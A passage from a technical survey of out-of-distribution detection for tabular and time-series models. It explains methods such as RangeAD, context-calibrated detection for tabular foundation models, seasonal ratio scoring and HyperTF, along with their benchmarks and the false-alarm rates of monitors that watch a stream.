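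Devos and colleagues found that this score detected adversarially altered rows better than an isolation forest, the local outlier factor or the model's own uncertainty. This result doesn't show how well the score detects new kinds of customer or patient.

The score can also miss unit errors. If the highest income threshold in any tree is £200,000, incomes of £300,000 and £300 million lead to the same leaves. The model doesn't become more confident at the larger value, as a ReLU network might, but the score doesn't rise either, so an engineer still has to check the range of each original column.

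Another option is to train several ensembles on random parts of the data and measure how much they disagree. If two ensembles both give a borrower a 50% chance of repaying, the case is a close call. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is the same, but the ensembles evidently haven't learned enough about such borrowers. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) uses this distinction to detect both errors and OOD rows. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) modifies the training so that disagreement grows outside the training data, which improved OOD detection. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), which covers ordered classes such as risk grades, the best measures for detecting errors differed from the best for detecting OOD rows.

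*General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) uses the trees to decide which columns matter. Irrelevant columns can hide a change in an important one. Suppose a table has 100 independent columns, each rescaled to a variance of 1. The squared distance between two ordinary rows averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. Shifting one column by 3 adds only 9 on average. If just five columns matter for the prediction, the squared distance over those five averages 10, with a standard deviation of 6, so the same shift is much easier to detect.

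OutPro, a method by Lu and Ishwaran, first finds the columns whose conditions in the trees affect the outcome. It then drops these conditions one at a time to find training rows that the forest treats as similar to the new row, and averages the distance to them over the important columns. It works for models that predict a number, which have no class probabilities. On 61 datasets with numeric outcomes, OutPro ranked best when Lu and Ishwaran changed the relationships between columns or moved values outside the observed range. Older outlier detectors did better when only the distribution within single columns changed. The test favoured OutPro somewhat, because it changed only columns that mattered for the prediction.

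### Learning the normal range of each neuron

When the model is a neural network, a detector can use its internal values instead, which takes little computation. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records the range of each neuron's values on normal training data, leaving out the lowest and highest 1%. A new row's anomaly score is the number of neurons whose values fall outside their ranges. In a network with 2,000 neurons, a typical training row scores about 40, and one suggested threshold for an alert is 200.

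Checking whether neuron values stay within their usual ranges can catch combinations that range checks on single columns miss, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 25 years of work experience. If one neuron computes years of experience minus age, the result is below −15 for most applicants but +6 for this one. A unit error should also push many neurons out of range, because their values change in proportion to the column. The network's growing confidence doesn't affect the score.

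Hinkamp and colleagues compared RangeAD with 18 anomaly detectors on 12 tables. Each table had several normal classes, which the network learned to tell apart, and an anomalous class that appeared only in the test. RangeAD's average AUROC was at least 0.79 for each of three network sizes, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder, the best of the other detectors. RangeAD scored the test data in about 2 milliseconds, roughly a hundredth of the autoencoder's time. This excludes the time to run the network, which is needed for the prediction anyway. Widening RangeAD's ranges beyond the lowest and highest values seen in training reduced false alarms but also lowered the AUROC to at most 0.76.

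Even untrained, the networks gave a higher average AUROC than almost all the competitors. Random combinations of columns evidently reveal many anomalies by themselves, and training on the task adds a smaller improvement. This helps when the anomalies have little to do with the model's task, but it also means that a high AUROC is weak evidence that RangeAD catches the model's errors, which the experiment did not measure.

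## Can a table monitor tell a new customer from a new kind of case?

Models for tables often receive rows about people, shops or hospitals that are missing from the training data. In the hospital tests, a detector succeeded if it flagged such patients, but many businesses want their monitors to accept new customers or sellers. For example, a model that sorts an online marketplace's listings into product categories has to work for the new sellers who join all the time. Its monitor should accept a listing for shoes from a new seller and raise an alert only when a listing fits none of the known categories. Most detectors are bad at telling a new seller from a new category, and tabular foundation models seem to make this harder.

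### How a foundation model uses its context

TabPFN, the best-known family of tabular foundation models, was trained on millions of artificial tables. It reads the context and labels the new rows in one pass, without changing its weights. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the newest version, the developer Prior Labs says that foundation models have replaced tree ensembles as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks.

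*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that an older version, TabPFN v2, behaves much like a weighted vote. In a late layer, it gives most weight to a handful of context rows that it treats as similar to the new row. A vote using only these weights closely matched the model's probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.89 over 49 datasets. When the researchers made all the weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. Another model, TabICLv2, acts more as if it averages the context rows of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row.

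In both cases, the prediction depends on how the new row compares with the context. Wu, Hao and colleagues explain in *CCD* why this is a problem for monitoring, using a simplified formula for the probability of class y:

p(y | x) = (α π(y) + Σᵢ βᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]) / (α + Σᵢ βᵢ)

Here π(y) is the prior probability of class y, before the model has processed any context, and α is the strength of that prior. The weight βᵢ falls from 1 towards 0 as the new row gets further from context row i, and 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if context row i has label y and 0 otherwise.

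Suppose there are two categories, π(y) is 0.5 for each, α is 1, and the context contains ten rows, all labelled "shoes". If the new listing is very close to all ten, each weight is 1 and the probability of shoes is 10.5/11, or 95%. If a new seller uses unusual prices and sizes, each weight might be 0.05, and the probability falls to 1/1.5, or 67%. The probability approaches 50% as the listing gets farther from the context, whatever the item is. Low confidence can therefore result from a new seller as easily as from a new category. Distance scores have the same weakness because they measure unfamiliarity directly.

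### A new person can look stranger than a new class

Wu and colleagues use "entity" for whatever the rows belong to, such as a seller, a patient or a period of time. They define open-entity OOD detection as accepting rows of known classes from new entities (a covariate shift) while rejecting rows of unknown classes (a semantic shift).

The clearest example is a table about phases of hand gestures. The median confidence of TabPFN v2 was 0.98 on known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 on known classes from new entities and 0.76 on a class missing from the context. In a test that used only familiar entities, low confidence would look like a useful warning, because the comparison would be between 0.98 and 0.76. In use, an engineer who set the threshold at 0.76 would catch about half of the unknown class but also flag more than half of the acceptable rows from new entities. Lowering the threshold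 to 0.51 would still flag half of those acceptable rows and would catch fewer than half of the unknown ones.

Confidence can also fail by being high on unknown classes. On four tables, including the gestures, its AUROC was below 24%, far worse than chance. Distance to the nearest context rows in the original columns had an AUROC of 84% to 87% on three of the four. Like the image classifier that confused dogs with cats, the model may have discarded the differences that set the unknown class apart. Distance can detect these differences, but it is also affected by differences between sellers or patients that are unrelated to the class.

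### What random splits hide

Experimenters usually split a table into context and test rows at random, so the same entities tend to appear in both. To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues kept the OOD rows fixed and changed only the ID test rows, replacing familiar entities with new ones. On six tables, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell, with drops ranging from 5.2 points for an isolation forest to 15.8 points for Mahalanobis distance on the model's embeddings. The ranking of the detectors also changed.

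In the original splits of those six tables, 62% to 92% of OOD rows came from familiar entities, so a test could confuse the effect of a new class with that of a new entity. Some evaluations also rank each score against the rest of the test batch. If every row in the batch comes from a new entity, ranking removes most of the shift they share and makes the detector look more tolerant of that shift than it is.

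An earlier test had already given weak results. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on four tables, leaving out one class at a time. Wu and colleagues cite this as a random-split evaluation. TabPFN v2's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.67, and three of its results were close to chance. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the model had potential for detecting new classes, but it ranked first on only two tables.

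### Turning familiar sellers into new ones

A foundation model treats a seller as new if the seller is missing from the context, and an engineer can arrange that by deleting rows. The method that Wu and colleagues propose, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), uses this to learn how acceptable new entities normally score:

1. Divide the entities in the context into up to five sets, or use five blocks of time if the table is ordered by date.
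2. Remove one set at a time and score its rows using the remaining context. These scores are the reference for known classes from new entities. Then repeat the process with random sets of rows, which shows how familiar entities score.
3. Compute three distances for each new row: the average distance to the ten nearest context rows in the original columns, the same distance using only the directions that separate the known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance in the model's embedding.
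4. Compare each distance with its reference and express the result as a normal score. A distance at the median of the reference scores 0, one above 84% of the reference scores 1, and one above 98% scores about 2.
5. Give less weight to distances that react strongly to new entities. If S is the probability that a row scores higher when its entity is missing than a row does under random removal, the weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − ½|. Add up the weighted scores and rescale the total to get v.
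6. Convert the model's confidence into a normal score u in the same way, with low confidence giving a high score. Its weight a is the share of rows that the model still predicts with more than 90% confidence after their entity has been removed.
7. Combine the two as s = (v + a u)/(1 + a).

In this invented example, the three distances have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, so their weights are in the proportion 0.4 to 0.8 to 0.6, or 22%, 44% and 33%. A listing with normal scores of 1, 2 and 1.5 has a weighted total of 1.61. Such totals have a standard deviation of 0.8 in the reference, so v is 2.0. The confidence score u is 0.5, and a is 0.5 because half of the removed rows kept a confidence above 90%. The final score is (2.0 + 0.25)/1.5 = 1.5, which is fairly unusual even for a new seller.

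CCD needs no OOD examples or retraining, only some extra passes through the model for each context. Comparing one score with a reference doesn't change the order of the rows, so it can't improve that score's AUROC. The reference helps by putting four scores on the same scale before CCD adds them up. It could also help an engineer choose a threshold, although the paper does not report how many false alarms such a threshold would produce.

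### How well does it work?

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called NEO-Tab (New-Entity OOD detection on Tables) from 14 tables that each have at least three classes and record which entity or period each row belongs to. In each, the unknown class is the smallest one with at least 30 rows, and all test rows come from new entities or later periods. The table shows percentages for selected detectors with TabPFN v2. A lower FPR95 is better.

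| Detector | AUROC, familiar entities | AUROC, new entities | FPR95, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.6 | 56.6 | 68.1 |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings | 85.6 | 73.6 | 59.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, embeddings | 83.8 | 67.5 | 64.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, original columns, tuned | 75.2 | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| Isolation forest | 71.3 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| CCD | 86.5 | 81.8 | 50.3 |

Mahalanobis distance is almost as good as CCD with familiar entities, but with new ones it falls behind the tuned nearest-neighbour detector, whose number of neighbours was chosen to make it react as little as possible to new entities. CCD scores 7.4 points higher than that detector and beats it on 12 of the 14 tables. The isolation forest loses only 0.8 points on the larger set, so not every detector there loses the 5 to 16 points seen on the first six tables.

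CCD had the highest average AUROC of the 17 detectors in the full comparison, but its lead over two of them, Mahalanobis distance on embeddings and an unsupervised detector based on TabPFN, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its lowest AUROC on a single table was 48.8%, about chance. Its FPR95 of 50.3% is too high for most uses. CCD's performance also depends on which class is treated as unknown. With the second-smallest class as OOD, its average AUROC was only 68.9%, against 64.1% for the tuned nearest-neighbour detector.

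Leaving out the confidence score lowered performance by 3.3 points, and leaving out the distance along class-separating directions lowered it by 2.4. Giving the three distances equal weights lowered it by 0.7, so the weighting in step 5 adds little. The paper does not test a version that uses familiar entities as the reference. That test would show how much the central idea contributes.

### Do foundation models suffer more than other models?

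In a separate comparison, switching from familiar to new entities lowered the AUROC of the MSP by 8.5 points for TabPFN v2, 8.6 for TabICLv2 and 9.2 for TabDPT, all foundation models. The loss was 5.1 points for CatBoost, a tree ensemble, and 2.1 for TabM, a neural network trained on each table. One table, with a loss of 37.7 points, accounts for a good part of the average. Wu and colleagues attribute the foundation models' larger losses to the way these models rely on the context. On a table of fetal heart recordings, TabPFN's confidence in its correct predictions fell more steeply with distance from the context than the trained models' confidence did. But on three other tables, confidence rose with distance, contrary to the simplified formula.

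Many similar rows per entity may also worsen predictions for other entities. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models*, gave six foundation models either one or 64 noisy measurements at each of 12 input values. The extra measurements improved predictions at those values in all 120 test runs, but worsened predictions halfway between neighbouring values in 16 to 91 of the runs, depending on the model. One reason is that these models treat every row as an independent draw, so repeated rows count as new evidence about which inputs are common. The effect could be smaller for customer records, which are rarely exact repeats.

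### When the reference is wrong

CCD assumes that the entities in the context and those that appear later come from the same distribution. If the marketplace opens in another country, the new sellers may all differ from the old ones, and removing old sellers from the context won't show how the new ones should score. Time blocks have the same problem when next year differs from every earlier period.

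The number of entities matters more than the number of rows. A hospital group with four sites has only four examples of a "new" hospital, however many patients it has treated. There is also a risk that removing a seller who accounts for an entire category will remove the category too, so the reference then includes rows from a temporarily unknown class.

The context also needs a column that identifies the entity, which anonymised tables may lack. Such a column can help the model too. Prior Labs found that including it moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth to first place on tables split by entity, in a comparison that excluded the largest tables. A monitor should probably ignore this column when computing distances, because a new seller's identifier never appears in the context.

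The preprint states several theoretical guarantees but omits the proofs. Some of the predictions can be checked by experiment, and the estimated sensitivity to new entities correlated strongly with the true sensitivity (0.86 to 0.92 across tables). CCD performed about as well with TabICLv2 and TabDPT, but the paper includes no test with TabPFN-3.5.

### Is the model right about the new customers?

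NEO-Tab counts an alert about a known class as a false alarm even if the model predicts the wrong class. Such an alert may be justified when TabPFN's confidence in its prediction for a row from a new entity is only 0.51. Other benchmarks show that models can lose a lot of accuracy on new groups, but they don't test whether a monitor would detect the loss.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes/no prediction tasks. A strong tree-based model was 34.5 points less accurate at new schools when predicting whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly, but only 1.3 points less accurate when predicting incomes in a new region. These gaps may be larger than usual because the researchers chose tasks where accuracy fell significantly. Across tasks and methods, accuracy on familiar data and the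 change in how common each answer was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data. A monitor that reads only inputs can't directly observe a change in how common each answer is.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models on three of these tasks. The models' AUROC for predicting the answers was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the new groups. As with the hospital predictions, AUROC may understate how much worse the predictions get. For loan repayment, one of the three tasks, Gardner and colleagues had found that accuracy fell by 22.6 points.

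*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) studied predictions of numbers, such as ships' power use and air temperature. Average errors were 6.6% to 58.3% higher under new conditions. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) presents BeyondArena, a much broader benchmark that supplied six of the tables in NEO-Tab. On BeyondArena's tables split by entity, foundation models did worse than tuned conventional models, though TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap.

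| Benchmark | Tables or tasks | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 15 | School, region, insurance type and others | Lost accuracy |
| Wild-Tab | 3 | Weather or climate, and time | Increase in average error |
| BeyondArena | 142 | Entity or period, on some tables | Quality of predictions |
| NEO-Tab | 14 | Entity or period, plus an unknown class | Detection of the unknown class |

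In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) present CALD, a monitor designed to detect lost accuracy in TabPFN and TabICL, but like a drift detector, it judges a whole batch of rows at a time. CALD keeps a small set of familiar, labelled rows called the anchor. For each new batch, it briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on the anchor while reversing the model's own predictions on the batch. If the batch resembles the anchor, these two goals conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the batch differs from the anchor, the model can meet both goals more easily, so an unusually low anchor loss triggers an alert.

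On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and raised fewer alarms about harmless ones. Some of the datasets come from image collections such as CIFAR-10, so the results don't all concern ordinary tables. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss falls under sufficiently severe shifts, but the proof's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. They also prove that the false alarm rate is at most 6% with a 5% target and 99 familiar batches for calibration. This guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because the researchers used known out-of-distribution data to choose the learning rate.

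The context itself might give an even earlier warning. In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) measured how often groups of similar rows broke apart inside TabPFN v2 as it processed artificial tables with known probabilities. In 45 runs on one type of table, errors in the model's confidence tended to be larger when groups broke apart more often (rank correlation 0.92). An engineer could perhaps use this measure to reject an unsuitable context, but they did not test it on new entities or real tables.

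## What counts as unusual in a time series?

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as the vibration of a pump or the electrical activity of a heart. Many devices record several measurements at once, and each is called a channel. A classifier usually receives a fixed-length stretch of the signal, called a window, and gives it one label, such as "healthy bearing" or "worn bearing". Unfamiliar windows are harder to detect than unfamiliar photographs, because signals can change in many ways and it is often unclear which changes matter.

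### How can a signal change?

Statisticians often divide a signal into a trend (a slow rise or fall), a season (a pattern that repeats at regular intervals) and noise (whatever is left). Each part can change for harmless reasons or for reasons that make the classifier unreliable, as in these invented examples for a pump.

| Part | Change | Harmless cause | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | The temperature slowly rises | Warmer weather | A coolant leak, which the classifier never learned |
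| Season | The rhythm gets faster | The operator has chosen a higher permitted speed | A new sensor takes readings less often |
| Noise | The readings scatter more | Another machine is running nearby | A new kind of fault is developing |

The new sensor causes trouble because a classifier's only input is a list of readings. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, the pump turns 50 times a second, so a sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second records 20 per turn. A sensor that takes 500 readings a second records only ten per turn. For a classifier trained on 20 readings per turn, ten per turn corresponds to a pump turning twice as fast.

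Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, point out that people can recognize out-of-distribution images by eye but find this hard with time series. They also note that time-series datasets tend to be small, with some classes much rarer than others, which makes it hard to learn what normal data look like.

Knowledge about one kind of signal may not help with another. A heartbeat has brief, sharp peaks separated by quieter stretches, while a turbine hums continuously. Signals also differ in which changes preserve their meaning. Playing a steady hum backwards changes little, but playing a recording of an engine starting backwards makes it resemble an engine stopping. Doubling the size of a pump's vibration might imitate a sensor mounted closer to the pump, or a worsening fault.

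Real changes of device or user can reduce accuracy considerably. In *WOODS* (2022), Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues trained classifiers on some sources and tested them on others. Accuracy at recognising activities from phones and watches fell from 93.4% to 84.4% on an unseen device. Accuracy at recognising sleep stages from brain signals fell from 75.1% to 62.8% on an unseen machine and from 72.5% to 67.3% in an unseen age group. The relevant part of a signal is also hard to isolate. An experimenter can often separate an animal from its background in an image, but a phone's readings mix the user's movements with sensor errors.

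These experiments measured accuracy, not detection. A perfect detector of new devices would discard more than five correct activity predictions for each wrong one.

### New classes from the same sensors

The broadest comparison of standard detectors on new classes is *TS-OOD* (2025), by Gungor, Rios and colleagues. For each of 13 multichannel datasets from a public archive, they trained classifiers on the first half of the classes and treated the other half as OOD. The ID and OOD classes in each dataset therefore come from the same source, and the test windows were split evenly between them. The datasets vary widely, as these five show.

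| Dataset | Channels | Readings per window | Training windows | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 2 | 8 | 7,494 | 10 |
| Epilepsy | 3 | 206 | 137 | 4 |
| EthanolConcentration | 3 | 1,751 | 261 | 4 |
| PhonemeSpectra | 11 | 217 | 3,315 | 39 |
| PEMS-SF | 963 | 144 | 267 | 7 |

The training counts cover all classes, including those left out of the classifier's training, so the classifier for Epilepsy had only about 70 windows if its classes were equally common. In PEMS-SF, which records motorway traffic, the classes are the days of the week. The detector therefore has to flag traffic from days of the week that the classifier wasn't trained on, which may be an odd requirement for a monitor.

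Gungor and colleagues trained three types of network: a ResNet, which detects local patterns; a transformer, which relates distant readings to each other; and an LSTM, which processes readings in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. One of the two main groups of detectors they tested uses the network's outputs or adjusts the internal values that produce them. This group includes MSP, energy, ODIN, ReAct (which limits unusually large internal values) and DICE (which leaves out less important connections). GradNorm, a related method, uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the network is to small changes.

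The other group models the embeddings of the known classes. It includes Mahalanobis distance and deep feature modelling (DFM), which works as follows in its original form:

1. For each known class, find the few directions in which its training embeddings vary most.
2. Describe a new embedding using only those directions.
3. Rebuild the embedding from this description and measure the error. A large error for every class suggests an unfamiliar window.

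Suppose a class's embeddings lie along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The point (3, 3) is on the line, so its error is zero. The closest point on the line to (2, 0) is (1, 1), so its error is √2, or about 1.41. Gungor and colleagues also tried versions of DFM that replace these steps with an isolation forest or a one-class support vector machine.

Most detectors, including ReAct and DICE, gave unreliable results. The original DFM and the version with a support vector machine did better on all three networks. The LSTM was clearly the worst network for detection, and the ResNet was slightly better on average than the transformer. One of the researchers, Nilesh Ahuja, had helped develop DFM, and the comparison leaves out nearest-neighbour distance. The results are therefore stronger evidence for modelling embeddings in general than for DFM in particular.

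A second experiment used contrastive training, which can teach a network to give altered copies of a window similar embeddings. Someone has to choose alterations that preserve the meaning, which is the difficulty described above. Gungor and colleagues tried seven:

- adding noise;
- shuffling segments;
- magnifying some parts more than others (magnitude warping);
- speeding up or slowing down parts;
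- cropping the window and stretching the rest;
- reversing time;
- hiding readings.

Magnitude warping was the alteration with the highest average AUROC, 0.634, followed by shuffling at 0.619. These averages cover only some of the datasets and include several detectors, the best of which scored higher. The choice of alteration made a large difference on individual datasets such as Libras, a set of hand movements, where the AUROC was 0.76 with magnitude warping and 0.61 with added noise. The ranking also changed between datasets, so an engineer can't rely on the average to choose an alteration.

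Contrastive training with magnitude warping improved average AUROC by 4.3% over ordinary training. ReAct and DICE gained most, while the MSP hardly changed.

Weak classifiers may explain some of the poor results. On average, the ResNet correctly classified only 74% of windows from known classes. With ordinary training, the correlation between AUROC and the classifier's accuracy was 0.885 for DFM and 0.491 for the MSP. Better classifiers might therefore make DFM more useful, although some datasets could be easier for both the classifier and the detector.

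Speed is not a serious obstacle. The six fastest detectors took between 0.158 and 0.234 milliseconds per window, about 1% of the time the pump in the example takes to turn once.

### Comparing a signal with what is left of it

Belkhouja and colleagues designed a detector specifically for time series. Their method, seasonal ratio scoring, assumes that every window x of class y consists of a fixed pattern S_y and a remainder r:

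x = S_y + r

1. Join all the training windows of a class end to end and extract the pattern that repeats in each window.
2. Subtract the pattern from each window to get the remainders.
3. Train one density model on the windows and another on the remainders. Both models take the class into account.
4. For a new window, take the class that the classifier predicts, subtract its pattern, and compute the ratio p(x | y) / p(r | y).
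5. Raise an alert if the ratio is much higher or much lower than the average ratio for familiar windows.

Belkhouja and colleagues treat the pattern as certain once the class is known, so only the remainder affects how likely a familiar window is. They therefore expect its two likelihoods to be similar, and those of a window from an unknown class to differ because it doesn't contain the pattern.

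In this invented example, a classifier labels three windows of four readings each as "walking". The pattern for that class is (0, 2, 0, −2). Familiar windows have ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Activity | Window | Remainder | Likelihood of window | Likelihood of remainder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | (0.1, 2.2, 0, −1.9) | (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1) | 0.020 | 0.019 | 1.05 |
| Falling | (0, 3, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 2) | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.00 |
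| Cycling | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 3) | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.25 |

The monitor accepts the first window and flags the other two.

This justification has a gap, because subtracting a fixed pattern moves every window by the same amount and doesn't change how densely the windows are packed. Two perfect density models would therefore give x and r the same likelihood for every window, familiar or not, and the ratio would always be 1. The method can only work because real models are imperfect and make different errors on unfamiliar windows. That may happen often, but it is hard to predict when.

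Timing causes another problem. If someone takes the same steps slightly later, the window might be (−2, 0, 2, 0). Subtracting the walking pattern leaves (−2, −2, 2, 2), although the person is still walking. Belkhouja and colleagues therefore added a version that stretches, shortens or shifts each window to match the pattern before subtracting it. This improved the results in 55% of tests within one field and 40% of tests across fields.

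### Does a signal from the same field make a harder test?

For tests within one field, the OOD windows came from another dataset of the same type, such as a different collection of human movements. For tests across fields, they came from a different type of data, such as brain signals or sound. The table compares the aligned version with likelihood regret, which briefly retrains a density model on each new window and measures how much the window's likelihood improves. The values are AUROCs averaged over the test pairs.

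| ID dataset | Likelihood regret, same field | Seasonal ratio, same field | Likelihood regret, other fields | Seasonal ratio, other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket (gestures) | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| HandMovementDirection (brain signals) | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| StandWalkJump (heart signals) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| All six main datasets | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

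On average, signals from another field were slightly harder to detect than signals from the same field, although one would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that datasets within a field also differ in their sensors and window lengths. Belkhouja and colleagues cut the OOD windows short or padded them with zeros to make them fit. A Libras window has 45 readings in two channels, so matching it to Epilepsy takes 161 zeros in each channel and a third channel of all zeros. Even so, the AUROC for this pair was only 0.82.

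The results on the six main datasets also give a favourable impression of seasonal ratio scoring. On PenDigits, likelihood regret detected all three same-field datasets perfectly, while seasonal ratio scoring had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.72. On BasicMotions, another set of human movements, neither method did much better than chance in same-field tests. Across all the multichannel datasets, seasonal ratio scoring beat likelihood regret in 62% of same-field tests.

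Gungor and colleagues criticise this kind of test because recordings from different sources can be easy to tell apart. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes the opposite criticism of TS-OOD, that holding out classes assumes the sensors and recording conditions stay the same, which is often untrue in practice. Both criticisms seem fair. A more useful test would include known classes from new devices as well as new classes. NEO-Tab does this for tables, with new sellers or patients in place of new devices.

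### Adding a frequency view

HyperTF, the method introduced in that May 2026 paper, uses two networks to examine each window. One processes the measurements in order, and the other processes their frequency spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is. For example, suppose a pump vibrates mainly at 50 cycles per second and a fault adds a weak vibration at 120. The added vibration may be hard to see in the original signal but appear as a separate peak in the spectrum.

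Each network produces an embedding scaled to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions (a hypersphere). Training moves both embeddings towards a shared point for the correct class and towards each other, by reducing

1 − z_tᵀ z_f

where z_t is the embedding from the original signal and z_f the one from the spectrum. The term is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For detection, the monitor joins the two embeddings and measures the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance to the training data. HyperTF changes how the classifier learns, so an engineer can't simply add it to an existing one.

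The researchers treated each of 158 datasets in turn as ID data and the others as OOD. The table covers near-OOD tests, in which both datasets contain the same type of signal. The last column gives the share of OOD windows accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of ID windows. SSD+ is a contrastive method that also uses a form of Mahalanobis distance.

| Detector | AUROC, one channel (%) | AUROC, several channels (%) | OOD accepted, several channels (%) |
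|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.5 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary classifier | 91.9 | 87.6 | 18.2 |
| SSD+ | 93.8 | 93.4 | 10.0 |
| HyperTF | 93.9 | 97.8 | 6.1 |
| HyperTF with other signals as training outliers | 94.1 | 98.2 | 4.9 |

HyperTF was clearly better than SSD+ on signals with several channels, but almost equal on signals with one. The MSP was close to chance, and in one group of far-OOD tests involving audio its AUROC was only 14.8%. As in TS-OOD, the embeddings contained information that the output scores didn't capture. On the same HyperTF network, trained with outliers, the near-OOD AUROC was 46.9% for the MSP, 54.3% for energy and 98.2% for a version of Mahalanobis distance.

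The frequency view did little to improve near-OOD AUROC. On signals with several channels, scaling the embeddings to length 1 raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 85.8% to 92.9%, and a learned transformation of the channels helped bring it to 95.7%. Adding the frequency view and the agreement term raised it only to 95.9%, although the share of OOD windows accepted fell from 10.2% to 7.9%. With Mahalanobis distance, the frequency view slightly lowered the AUROC.

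These tests may also be easier than real use. The researchers gave all windows the same shape by stretching or shortening them, with straight lines drawn between readings, and by dropping or copying channels. If they fitted a PenDigits window to EthanolConcentration, its eight readings would become seven straight lines of about 250 readings each, and the third channel would be a copy of the first. A detector could recognise such a window from the effects of resizing alone.

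### Have pretrained models improved detection?

Gungor and colleagues said detection was difficult partly because pretrained time-series models were lacking, and they trained all their networks from scratch. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues had noted the same lack in 2022. Several such models now exist, including Chronos for forecasting and *Mantis* (2025), designed for classification.

The most direct test of detection with a pretrained model gave discouraging results. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (November 2026) took a model pretrained on unlabelled recordings of brain activity and fine-tuned it to recognise four common types of epileptic seizure in 15-second windows. They then tested whether seven scores could detect four rare types. Mahalanobis distance had the highest average AUROC, only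 0.66, and the differences among the best scores were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the researchers left out each common type in turn, every score had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58.

The task is difficult in ways that pretraining may not fix. The windows of known types came from patients who were not in the training data, so a detector had to distinguish a new type of seizure from a new patient. The number of windows it rejected varied greatly between patients. Two of the known types are also "non-specific" labels, used when there isn't enough evidence to classify a seizure more precisely, so these seizures may resemble some of the rare types. Because all seven scores used the same pretrained model, the results don't show whether pretraining helped.

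Pretraining has so far brought only modest gains in ordinary classification. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with copies that had random weights, by training simple classifiers on the embeddings from each. Average accuracy was 68.9% with pretraining and 66.4% without it, and the gain was statistically significant for only one of the seven models after correction for multiple comparisons. On the datasets that every method could handle, ROCKET, an older method based on random filters, reached 75.4%, compared with 73.1% for Mantis, the best pretrained model. Pretraining could still help detection more than classification, because a feature that doesn't help separate the known classes may reveal a new one.

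Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*. They trained 17 small networks on four sources and measured how much each network's embeddings changed when they varied its weights within the range that training had left uncertain. This measure of uncertainty generally rose as new datasets became less similar to the training data, but it levelled off early for networks trained on sound, so it could not separate distant datasets well. They averaged it over whole datasets and did not test whether it could identify single windows from an unknown class.

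Embeddings from Chronos also help detect anomalies. In *ChronosAD* (2026), Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues found that removing these embeddings lowered average AUROC by about 18 points. But their detector learned from labelled anomalies, which a monitor for unknown classes would not have. *THEMIS* (2025) combines Chronos embeddings with an outlier detector without retraining Chronos, but it too looks for anomalies rather than new classes.

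None of these experiments tests whether pretrained embeddings reveal an unknown class better than other embeddings do. Researchers could test this by repeating Gungor and colleagues' experiment with a pretrained model, a copy with random weights and a network trained only on the known classes.

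## When should a monitor watching a stream raise an alarm?

Suppose a pump sends one reading per second and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary readings. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the operator would get 864 false alarms a day, even though a 1% rate would look good in a comparison of detectors. The service with a million conversations had the same problem.

The operator could wait for three flagged readings in a row before raising an alarm. If readings were independent, this would produce a false alarm about once every 12 days. But successive readings tend to be similar, so unusual ones come in runs. If a flagged reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the operator still gets about 110 false alarms a day. AUROC doesn't measure this effect because it doesn't depend on the order of the readings.

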